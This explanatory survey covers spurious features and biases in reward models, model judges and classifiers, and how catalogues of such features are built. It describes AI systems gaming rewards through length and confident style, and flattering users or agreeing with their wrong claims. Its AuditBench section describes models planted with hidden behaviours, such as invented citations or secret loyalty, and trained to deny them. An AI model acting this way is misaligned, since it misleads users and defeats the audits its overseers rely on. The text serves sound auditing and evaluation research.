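Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores, r₁ and r₂, into a probability:

P(answer 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people often choose longer answers because those answers are more complete, the model can fit the choices by rewarding completeness, length or both. More data of the same kind may not determine which of these the model rewards, because many different reward functions explain the same preferences (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*).

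Other cues correlate with preferred answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a dataset used to train many reward models. When only one answer was a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. *UNMASK* automatically found length and formatting cues in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. Experiments with planted cues show that reward models learn from such patterns. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a sycophantic prefix in the training data lowered a standard reward model's score by 11.4 points on in-distribution tests and 5.8 points on OOD tests.

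Developers then train a second model to raise its score without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard method, the best possible result has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

A smaller β lets the model move further from where it started, so even a small difference in score can have a large effect. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly said the cat illustrates superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which is wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised the score to 4.66.

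The extra clause therefore added 0.19 points and the correct term 0.01. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the long wrong answer's 0.18-point lead over the short right one gives only a 54% chance that someone would prefer it. But if β is 0.1 and the two answers were equally likely before training, training would make the wrong one about six times as likely as the right one (e^1.8). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a model learns that longer answers reliably score higher even when they are no more helpful or accurate.

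### Changing one property of an answer

To measure such preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues changed one property of an answer at a time. They tested length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which here means excessive agreement with the user. For each property, the test had five steps:

1. The researchers collected 100 questions. For sycophancy, each question expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy.
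2. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to add the property, for example by making it longer.
3. GPT-4o rewrote the result again to remove the property. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, because comparing a rewrite with the original would also measure the side effects of rewriting.
4. Four reward models scored both versions, and three model judges chose between them.
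5. Three people chose between the same two versions or called them a tie, and the majority decided.

The *skew* is the share of pairs in which a grader prefers the version with the property. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the grader and the human majority disagree. A grader can have the same skew as the human majority and still disagree with it on every pair, for example if each chooses the longer answer in half the pairs but never in the same ones.

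The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, roughly as often as people did. The reward models were also close to people on sycophancy, but the model judges chose the agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Across all five properties, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

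Some of that disagreement comes from the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement rate for length implies that all three people chose the same answer in only about 16% of the pairs kept in the study. Three random votes would match 25% of the time, although ties may account for some of the difference. A majority vote on a single length pair is therefore weak evidence of what people prefer, and even an excellent grader would often disagree with it. The gap in skew is more reliable because it averages over many pairs, but the human figure of 33.7% still has a margin of error of about 10 points.

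The edits also changed more than one property. In a sample pair on the benefits of exercise, the longer version added that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, mentioned cortisol, and said that people "may" benefit where the shorter one said that exercise helps. A grader might rate the longer version higher for the new information or lower for the hedging, so a difference in ratings might not be due to length alone.

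### When the wrong answer looks better

RM-Bench depends less on human taste because one answer in each pair is correct. It has about 1,300 questions on general knowledge, safety, maths and code. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so the grader can't find the right one by recognizing a stronger model's style. Each answer comes in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown, a set of marks for headings, bold text and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per question:

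- *Easy:* the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- *Normal:* both answers have the same style.
- *Hard:* the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of them, where guessing would score 50%.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
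| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the highest average score but did slightly worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. It scored 28.4% on those in maths and 30.7% on those in code, so style usually outweighed correctness in both.

SOLAR did better when the right answer was the plainer one, which suggests that it has the opposite preference, for plain answers. A high score in the hard column alone does not show that a grader ignores style, because a grader that ignored style would score about the same in all three columns.

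The versions also differ in content. In the general-knowledge questions, the concise right answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, so the concise answers must leave out a lot. Some graders may have preferred a detailed wrong answer because the rest of it was useful.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *reWordBench* by making the same kind of edit to both answers. Putting an answer in quotation marks might justifiably lower its score, but if both answers have them, the better one should still score higher. They also found a shortcut in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. In its maths questions, the right answer always had its final result in a box, and the wrong answer always had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

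Liu and colleagues also looked at models trained with four of the reward models. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on general-knowledge questions tended to produce models with less style bias. This link matters most to developers, but four reward models are too few to establish it.

### Biases in model judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five model judges on pairs of answers whose correct verdict was meant to be a tie. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one was in Markdown and the other in plain prose. In another, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the Markdown or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall preference.

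| | Markdown | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Every judge preferred Markdown to some extent, but they differed on length. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of only six verdicts in 50 pairs, so it may be chance. When Soumik truncated an answer, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. They could therefore recognize useful extra length, although three of them also rewarded padding.

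To check whether Markdown makes answers better, Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73–97% of the time. This suggests that those four judges overvalue Markdown, but two people are too few to show how much readers in general value it.

### What counts as spurious

Formatting is harder to classify as spurious than the exclamation mark in the film reviews, because it can make an answer easier to read. If a user asks for the benefits of exercise, one answer might say in a sentence that exercise strengthens the heart, builds bone and improves mood, while another might give the same benefits as a numbered list. Whether a grader should prefer the list depends on the grading standard.

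| Standard | What the grader should do with this pair |
|---|---|
| No effect | Give both answers the same score |
| Human effect | Prefer the list as often as people do |
| Intended effect | Prefer whichever format suits the task |

Soumik's test uses the *no-effect* standard. It needs no human votes once the evaluator has checked that the content is the same. But it counts any preference for the list as a bias, even if every reader finds the list clearer.

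Bharadwaj and colleagues use the *human-effect* standard. People in their study chose the more structured answer almost 90% of the time, so by this standard a grader should strongly prefer the list. If Soumik's two annotators are the reference instead, the grader should prefer formatting only slightly. The studies used different texts and kinds of formatting, and an evaluator has to decide which readers and questions represent the intended use.

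A grader that matches human preferences also copies human mistakes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, so a grader that did the same would show no excess skew relative to them, even if some of those answers confirmed a false belief.

The *intended-effect* standard starts from what the answer is for. A voice assistant would read the answer aloud, so its developer might want the grader to prefer the sentence. A developer who makes slides might want the list, and one who cares only about accuracy would want equal scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, apply this standard to length. They don't require a reward model to ignore length everywhere, but a right answer to a maths problem should not lose to a wrong one because it is wordy. For expressions of uncertainty, they specify a full order:

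r(right, direct) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

All five reward models tested scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and hedging a right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

Sycophancy also has to be judged against the intended behaviour, because agreeing with the user is correct when the user is right. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could already answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user. The five models favoured wrong suggestions 24% to 63% of the time (the intended rate is 0%) and correct suggestions 60% to 99.6% of the time (the intended rate is 100%). The researchers tried to remove the models' internal representation of agreement, but could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

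The intended-effect standard best fits the definition of a spurious feature, because whether a feature is spurious depends on the intended task. The no-effect standard gives the same result when the developer wants style ignored, as does the human-effect standard when the aim is to predict which answers people will choose. The drawback of the intended-effect standard is that someone has to state the intention before seeing the results, which is much easier for a maths problem than for career advice.

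### Correcting for a cue

A developer who corrects a bias can introduce the opposite one. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between a wrong solution to a maths problem and a right one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or wordy (477). An older reward model was more likely to choose the right solution when it was wordy. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, were less likely to choose the right solution when it was wordy, and sometimes chose a short wrong solution over a long right one.

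The choice of standard also affects whether a correction counts as an improvement. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to rank answers with an added property below good answers without it. This lowered the skew for length by 15.2 points, which brought the reward models closer to human preferences. It also lowered the skew for list structure by 10 points, although their preference for lists already matched that of humans. Both changes would count as progress under a standard that requires these properties to have no effect.

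Penalizing one cue can also cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model and subtracted from the reward for each token. With the largest penalty, the model's answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but its accuracy on factual questions from TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence. They argue that the training shifted from rewarding length to rewarding confidence, since hedging takes extra words. The rise in confidence is small, and shorter answers may lose accuracy for other reasons. Still, someone who measured only length would have judged the penalty a success and missed the drop in accuracy.

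Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot always reveal this problem. A correction can produce identical results on those answers yet improve one trained model and worsen another, depending on which model the developer started from. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a model or select answers, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers.

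## Building a catalogue of spurious features

A developer who retrains a model can check the length, confidence and sycophancy of its responses because researchers have identified these as likely problems, but cues that nobody has listed go unmeasured. A *feature catalogue* is a list of named spurious features, each with a way to detect it and a measure of how much a model relies on it. Researchers have built large catalogues for image classifiers, but those for language models are much smaller and usually cover a single task.

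### A catalogue for image classifiers

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) catalogues spurious features for part of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images per class. These features, such as fingers in pictures of band aids, help a classifier recognise an object but are not part of it.

They started with a network trained to withstand small changes to pixels, because its neurons tend to respond to things that people can recognise. The layer just before the output has 2,048 neurons, and the score for each class is a weighted sum of their activations. The importance of neuron j for class i is therefore

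importance(i, j) = (average activation of j on images classified as i) × (weight from j to class i)

For each class, the researchers took the five most important neurons. Crowd workers saw the five images that activated a neuron most, with heatmaps highlighting the relevant regions and copies altered to activate the neuron even more. Five workers judged whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or background. The feature counted as spurious if most of them placed it outside the main object.

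Of the 1,160 class-feature pairs, which covered 232 classes, 160 were spurious. To measure how much a classifier relied on a feature, Singla and Feizi added a little noise to the part of the image that showed it. Noise on the fingers lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy on band aids by 41.5 points, and noise on flowers lowered its accuracy on butterflies by 21.5 points.

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the catalogue to all 1,000 classes. It then had 5,000 class-feature pairs, including 630 spurious features in 357 classes. They measured reliance without altering any images. For each image x in class c, they averaged the activations rᵢ(x) of the class's spurious neurons, after adjusting for each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ in that class:

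spuriosity(x, c) = average over spurious neurons i of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

An image of an otter in water scores high, and one of an otter on land scores low. The *spurious gap* is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-scoring validation images in a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. All 89 models that Moayeri and colleagues tested did worse overall on the low-scoring images. The gaps for individual classes were also highly correlated across models, so the researchers concluded that training data affect these biases far more than training methods do.

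Even this catalogue is incomplete. The other 643 classes may have spurious features that were not among the top five. Singla and Feizi also warn that the method may miss features such as gender or race, which a heatmap cannot pick out.

Several properties of ImageNet classifiers made the catalogue possible. The classes are fixed, so people can decide what is spurious for each one. For example, flowers are part of what defines a daisy but are spurious for a monarch butterfly. Each class has a single output, so the weights show which neurons affect it. People can also label a neuron by looking at a few pictures, and the training images are public.

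A text classifier such as BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI has a fixed set of classes, with one output for each. A chatbot writes whole answers to all kinds of requests, and whether a word like "not" is spurious depends on the request. Its neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label, and its developer usually hasn't published the training data.

### Searching text for phrases

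Early automatic searches for shortcuts in text mostly counted words and word pairs. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, extended the search to phrases of any length. Their program learned a grammar from unlabelled sentences and used it to divide each sentence into nested phrases. It then ranked the phrases by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a phrase is present reduces uncertainty about the label. If Z is 1 when the phrase is present and 0 otherwise, and Y is the label, then

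I(Z; Y) = Σ p(y, z) log [ p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z)) ]

In IMDb film reviews, the program found a group of phrases that included "10 / 10" and "highly recommended". Of the 486 training reviews that contained one of them, 98.8% were positive. Mentions of a length of time, such as "30 minutes", were a weaker signal. Of the 1,412 reviews that contained one, 76.7% were negative.

Friedman and colleagues used a grammar that aligns the words of two sentences to find 1,235 SNLI pairs in which the hypothesis replaced the subject with an opposite, such as "man" with "woman". Of these pairs, 91.1% were contradictions. But replacing "man" with "woman" often makes a caption false, so a model that uses this cue is partly doing the task as intended.

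The method was also too slow for long sentences. The amount of computation grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both lengths multiplies it by 64. The researchers therefore left out about 20% of SNLI and 30% of a dataset of paired questions.

### Rules that a program can check

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, has a language model propose the patterns. On MultiNLI, it worked as follows:

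1. GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples without their labels, 40 at a time, and proposed 625 patterns. It wrote each one as a true-or-false rule in the Python programming language. One rule, for example, is true when the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise.
2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the rules matched their descriptions, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. Removing duplicates and rules that still failed left 172.
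3. A program tested each rule for a statistical link with each label, first on 70% of the examples and then on the other 30%. It ranked the rules that passed both times and kept ten.
4. GPT-4o edited examples to remove each pattern without changing the right label. A program confirmed that the rule was now false, and Qwen3-32B judged the label without seeing the original one.
5. The researchers compared the classifier's probabilities before and after the edit.

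Step 3 uses Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the observed one if the rule and the label were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 tests, so a 5% threshold would produce about 26 false alarms even if no rule had a real link. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure lowers the threshold to limit the expected share of false alarms among the links it accepts. Here it lowered the threshold to about 0.4%.

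A link also had to have an *odds ratio* of at least 1.5. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the rule is true, divided by the odds when it is false. In the toy film reviews, the odds of a positive label are 9 to 1 with an exclamation mark and 1 to 9 without one, so the odds ratio is 81.

A feature counted as used by the classifier if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop was statistically significant. The table shows five of the ten features, with the change in probability for BERT.

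| Rule | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
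| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The test confirmed nine of the ten features for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same results in all three training runs. The ten features fall into only three groups: three measure word overlap, six involve negations or words like "always", and one concerns length.

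A strong correlation between a feature and the label in the data does not guarantee that the model relies on that feature. The paper cites the last feature in the table as evidence of this, but the evidence is weak. Removing that feature changed BERT's probabilities more than removing the one above it, which passed the test. The researchers had only 27 usable edits for the last feature, so the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

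The result for word overlap may exaggerate reliance on a shortcut. Only 39% of the pairs that share more than two words are entailments, compared with 33% of all pairs, yet this rule had the largest effect. Joshi and colleagues showed that pairs with little overlap can require different knowledge, so replacing the shared words may make an entailment harder to recognise. That would lower the probability even for a model that used no shortcut.

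A catalogue should also give each feature's exact rule, because a description alone can mislead anyone who tries to repeat the test. For example, one feature is described as "contradictory absolutes in premise and hypothesis", but its rule is true when exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere".

#### Sentiment and toxic comments

For film-review sentiment, the program found ten features in each of two datasets, mostly words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Thirteen of the 20 had enough examples to test, and BERT relied on none of them by the test's standard. Removing a feature changed the predicted probability by less than 1 percentage point on average. The researchers expected this because such words express the sentiment the task is meant to measure. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so BERT could still infer it from the rest of the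 review. The result shows that no single tested feature was essential, and it comes from one training run of one model.

For toxic comments, the causal test confirmed that both BERT and RoBERTa used all ten features. Many were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which should not make a comment toxic. But the feature with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot", which often do make a comment toxic. The test can show that a model uses a feature, but someone still has to judge whether the feature is spurious.

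Once a rule is in the catalogue, a program can use it to sort training data into groups. Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced across these groups raised its worst-group accuracy on toxic comments from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. With groups based on single words, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%.

#### Preference data without a causal test

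The researchers also applied the search to RewardBench2, whose examples contain preferred and rejected answers. These are some of the links it found:

| Part of the benchmark | Feature of the answer | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected answers | 6.39 |
| Safety | An apology | Preferred answers | 25.5 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred answers | 22.7 |
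| Factuality | Markdown headings | Preferred answers | 2.83 |
| Ties | The name of a Harry Potter house | Preferred answers | 3.60 |

There was no reward model to test, so the search stopped before the edits. The links therefore describe the benchmark, not any model's preferences. Long answers in the focus set were usually rejected, so a reward model that favoured length would do badly there. An apology in the safety set often comes with a refusal, which may be the right answer to a harmful request. The Harry Potter link probably comes from a few questions on that subject.

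### Finding features inside a model's representations

A sparse autoencoder can find features without anyone writing a rule. It is a network that learns to rebuild a long list of numbers, such as the numerical representation of an answer, using only a few features at a time from a much larger set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable property, which a person or another model can then describe.

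Movva, Milli and colleagues applied this to preference data in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025). They trained autoencoders on representations of the answers, then selected the features that best predicted which answer people chose. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, gives "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers" as an example of a feature description. It reports that 5 to 10 such descriptions accounted for much of what could be predicted about preferences in each of six datasets.

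A catalogue of cues from one preference dataset may be wrong for another, even if both aim to measure helpfulness. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while annotators for two other datasets disliked them. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote between models' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Correcting the labels on the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without lowering general performance.

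These features describe people's preferences. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a reward model's own scores to find that model's preferences. The researchers generated explanations for its scores on 50 pairs of answers, kept those that passed a counterfactual test, and grouped them into six possible biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. These are more specific than "length" or "confidence", which makes them easier to edit into an answer. But this sample can reveal only biases that affect one model's scores on those 50 pairs.

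Labelling is also harder than it was for ImageNet. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports too many features for people to interpret by hand (the feature numbers run past 60,000), so GPT-4o described each one from the texts that activated it. Singla and Feizi's crowd workers also labelled neurons from the images that activated them most, but people then checked that the labels held for further images.

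### Starting from a model's answers

When nobody can search the training data, researchers can start from the model's errors instead. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses errors to build a catalogue for models that answer questions about images. For example, a model may say that it is raining when the image shows a person holding an umbrella on a sunny day.

The researchers narrowed the errors down in stages.

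| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Questions from existing benchmarks | 55,911 |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o attributed its error to a spurious feature | 1,717 |
| People agreed | 194 |
| Generated images confirmed the effect | 124 |

In the last stage, they generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept a feature if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate when it was present. With only ten images of each kind, some features could pass by chance. If a feature had no effect and each model answered any image correctly with 70% probability, at least one of three independent models would show a gap that large about 30% of the time. Of the features tested, 64% passed, so many of the effects are probably real, but some of the 124 may not be.

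The researchers then tested 15 models. On the original 124 images, the best model scored 35.0%, below the 40.7% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 17.3%, but the set consists of questions it had already answered wrongly. On the generated images with misleading features, GPT-4o scored 47.2% and the best model scored 50.5%. All 15 models scored between 68% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

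A catalogue can help even with features it leaves out. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated images for some features raised its accuracy on others from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its score on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points.

A search that starts from a model's errors misses shortcuts that led only to correct answers. Singla and Feizi did not rely on model errors for this reason: a classifier could use a spurious feature and still label every image in a class correctly. If every umbrella in the source benchmarks were in the rain, the umbrella cue would cause no errors and would not appear in the catalogue.

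In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for features that changed models' decisions, whether or not the decisions were wrong. Their program tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model read 30 example applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposed features that might matter. The program then added or removed each feature in hundreds of applications and counted how often the decision changed in each direction. It reported a feature only if one direction was significantly more common and the tested model cited the feature as a reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

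Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. In hiring, the program found that QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4.0 points, a bias that earlier manual studies had not covered. A third of the reported biases are uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals include zero. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the case, since speaking Spanish may be useful in some jobs.

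### Undisclosed data and open-ended answers

UNMASK needs labelled examples from the training distribution to find correlations, and evaluators rarely have these for large language models. Publishing the training data would only partly solve this, because the data contain no list of features or task labels to compare. Yang, Lee and colleagues began with errors because they consider it impractical to annotate possible cues across web-scale data.

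Reliance on a spurious feature is harder to measure when answers are open-ended. A classifier assigns a probability to each label, so an evaluator can calculate how much an edit to the input changes those probabilities. Arcuschin and colleagues got a similar measure from language models by requiring a yes-or-no decision, and SpuriVerse uses multiple-choice questions. If the task is to write career advice, someone has to decide which differences between two answers matter. A model judge can do this at scale, but its judgments may be biased by length or formatting.

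Asking for a fixed choice also limits what the catalogue covers. A cue might leave a loan decision unchanged but make the explanation ruder or less accurate, and a count of approvals would not show it.

### Features that no simple rule detects

A Python rule can count words or look for "never", but it cannot reliably tell whether a text is sarcastic or a claim is false. *UNMASK* acknowledges that its rules miss topic, style and other features that depend on meaning. On the RewardBench2 subset for following precise instructions, none of the paper's 95 candidate rules had a significant link with the preferred answer. The researchers could not tell whether the data contained no surface cues or only cues that their rules could not express.

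Using a language model as the detector covers more features but adds errors. In UNMASK's comparison, Qwen3-32B agreed with programmed rules 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% on rules that combined conditions or used negation. Features such as flattery have no exact rule to check the model against.

Sparse autoencoders find features without written rules, but they can produce features that nobody can name. Even a clear description may not fit every text that activates the feature. Before adding a feature to the catalogue, researchers need to add and remove the described property in new texts and check that the feature's activation changes.

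### Combinations and cost

Testing features one at a time is cheap. One full UNMASK run on MultiNLI cost $9.54, including $7.12 to generate and check the edits for ten features. But these tests may miss features that affect a model's predictions only in combination. In the toxicity data, removing interjections together with other cues changed BERT's predictions, but removing interjections alone had no significant effect.

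A list of n features contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 172 rules that remained before the statistical tests would form 14,706 pairs, and testing them all would cost about $10,000 at the same cost per item. Testing all groups of three would cost about $590,000. The search could skip combinations that rarely occur, but a model may fail on those.

Even testing every pair of features might not be enough, because the ranking from pairs in the feature-strength experiment did not carry over directly to six features.

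UNMASK also removes several features at once when they occur together, unless the researchers set it to target only one. It therefore measures the effect of the whole edit, which can overstate the effect of each feature. For example, an edit that removes "no" from a hypothesis may also remove a contrast with "all" in the premise.

### Differences between models

A feature catalogue for one model may not apply to another. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same MultiNLI data, but the test confirmed three features only in BERT. In the random-text experiments described earlier, different models also changed their answers on different questions.

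Results for image classifiers are more encouraging. Moayeri and colleagues found similar class-by-class gaps in 89 models, but those models sorted images into the same 1,000 classes and mostly learned from the same images. Large language models differ in their data, their post-training and the instructions their developers give them, so there is less reason to expect one catalogue of spurious features to cover them all.

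Differences between models can also come from the method. Arcuschin and colleagues tested gender in hiring in six ways, such as changing pronouns, changing first names or adding the word "male". Gemma 3 27B had a reported bias in one version and Claude Sonnet 4 in four. But the lack of a reported bias could mean that the test found no effect, the program never proposed that version for that model, or the model had cited gender as a reason. A catalogue should keep these cases separate, because only a test of the feature can provide evidence that a model does not rely on it.

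### Counting what is missing

Researchers keep finding spurious features that earlier lists lacked. Besides known biases in reward models, Fein and colleagues found preferences for the styles of particular models and for answers in certain positions. These findings don't show how many features the earlier lists missed in total.

One way to estimate the total number of spurious features in a dataset is to run two searches and see how much their results overlap. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. If two catches of ten fish have eight fish in common, the estimate is 10 × 10 / 8, or about 12 or 13 fish. When the UNMASK researchers replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, a model judge scored the match between the two top-ten lists at eight out of ten. The same formula would give 12 or 13 shortcuts for MultiNLI, but this isn't a reliable total because both searches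 would miss many of the same features. Each kept just ten features and could propose only patterns that fit in a Python rule.

A better check is to count how many known features a search recovers. The toxic-comment dataset allows this because its annotators marked mentions of eight identity groups. UNMASK didn't use those labels, and its top ten features covered six of the groups. It missed "male" and "female", which were as easy to express in a rule as the features it found. The result is useful, but it covers only one dataset.

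Planting a known behaviour gives the evaluator more control. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models to avoid admitting the behaviour. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

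The investigator repeated each audit 16 times for every set of tools. The table shows the average success rate with ordinary chat alone and with several added tools.

| Tools available | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5 |
| Records of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3 |
| Opening words for the model's reply, written by a helper model | 51.6 |
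| Plain text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0 |

Even with the best tool, the investigator missed the behaviour 42% of the time. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. Success also varied by behaviour. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17.

The tools' success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When a model had learned it from documents describing it and then had the weaker training against confession, the best tool found it 86.6% of the time. The tools helped much less when the model had learned from example conversations. A high recovery rate on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore be weak evidence that the tools would find behaviours that arise in ordinary training.

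These behaviours are also broader than most spurious features. An investigator may notice flattery in a normal conversation, but would have to compare many pairs of applications to find a 3.7-point preference in loan decisions. The investigator also knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and nine of its ten guesses could be wrong without affecting the score. Someone auditing an ordinary model doesn't know how many features there are to find, and each wrong guess takes time to test.

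An audit that misses a behaviour has failed only if the model has that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than the original Llama model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. A model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven models passed. The paper's method for uncovering behaviours worked on all seven, but these were the models whose behaviour was already easy to observe with the right prompt.

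## Whether the benchmarks agree and how long their findings last

Robustness tests differ in what they change, so a model can pass one and fail another without either result being wrong. The table compares six designs.

| Design | What varies | What stays fixed | Can show | Cannot show | Cost | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a named feature | One feature of the input | The right answer | How far a trained model relies on that feature | Reliance on features nobody named | Low (UNMASK spent about $10 on ten features) | Edits that change something else too |
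| Planted correlation | The link between cue and label in training | The model and training method | Which of two cues a model learns | How far existing models rely on either | High, with many training runs | Cues cleaner than natural ones |
| Shifted dataset | The source of the texts | The task | Accuracy on similar new data | Why accuracy fell | Low once labelled data exist | Shortcuts that still work on the new data |
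| Adversarial search | Any edit the evaluator permits | The right answer | That failures exist | How common they are | High if people check the samples | Invalid samples and selection against one model |
| Rewording or added text | Wording, layout or context | The question | How steady the answers are | Whether a model follows a cue to the label | Several runs per question | Sampling noise |
| Procedural generation | Names, numbers and other details | The templates | Whether a model only memorised old questions | Whether it learned the templates' patterns | Low once the program exists | Shortcuts in the templates |

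### Whether success on one test predicts success on another

Gupta and colleagues (2023) come closest to a direct comparison, because they tested fine-tuned models on several of these designs. Their best models handled word overlap in HANS well but did much worse on contrast sets, CheckList and ANLI. Results can also differ within one design, as they did between school maths and named entities in FLUKE.

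Accuracy on the line might suggest more agreement, but that pattern can hold among models that share a shortcut.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions in six common benchmarks and tested 34 models. Rankings also stayed fairly stable here, but scores fell. Suppose three models score 90%, 75% and 60% on the original questions, and 82%, 67% and 52% on the reworded ones. The order is the same, but the best model now makes almost twice as many errors. Someone could use either version to choose a model, but not to find out how often it will be wrong.

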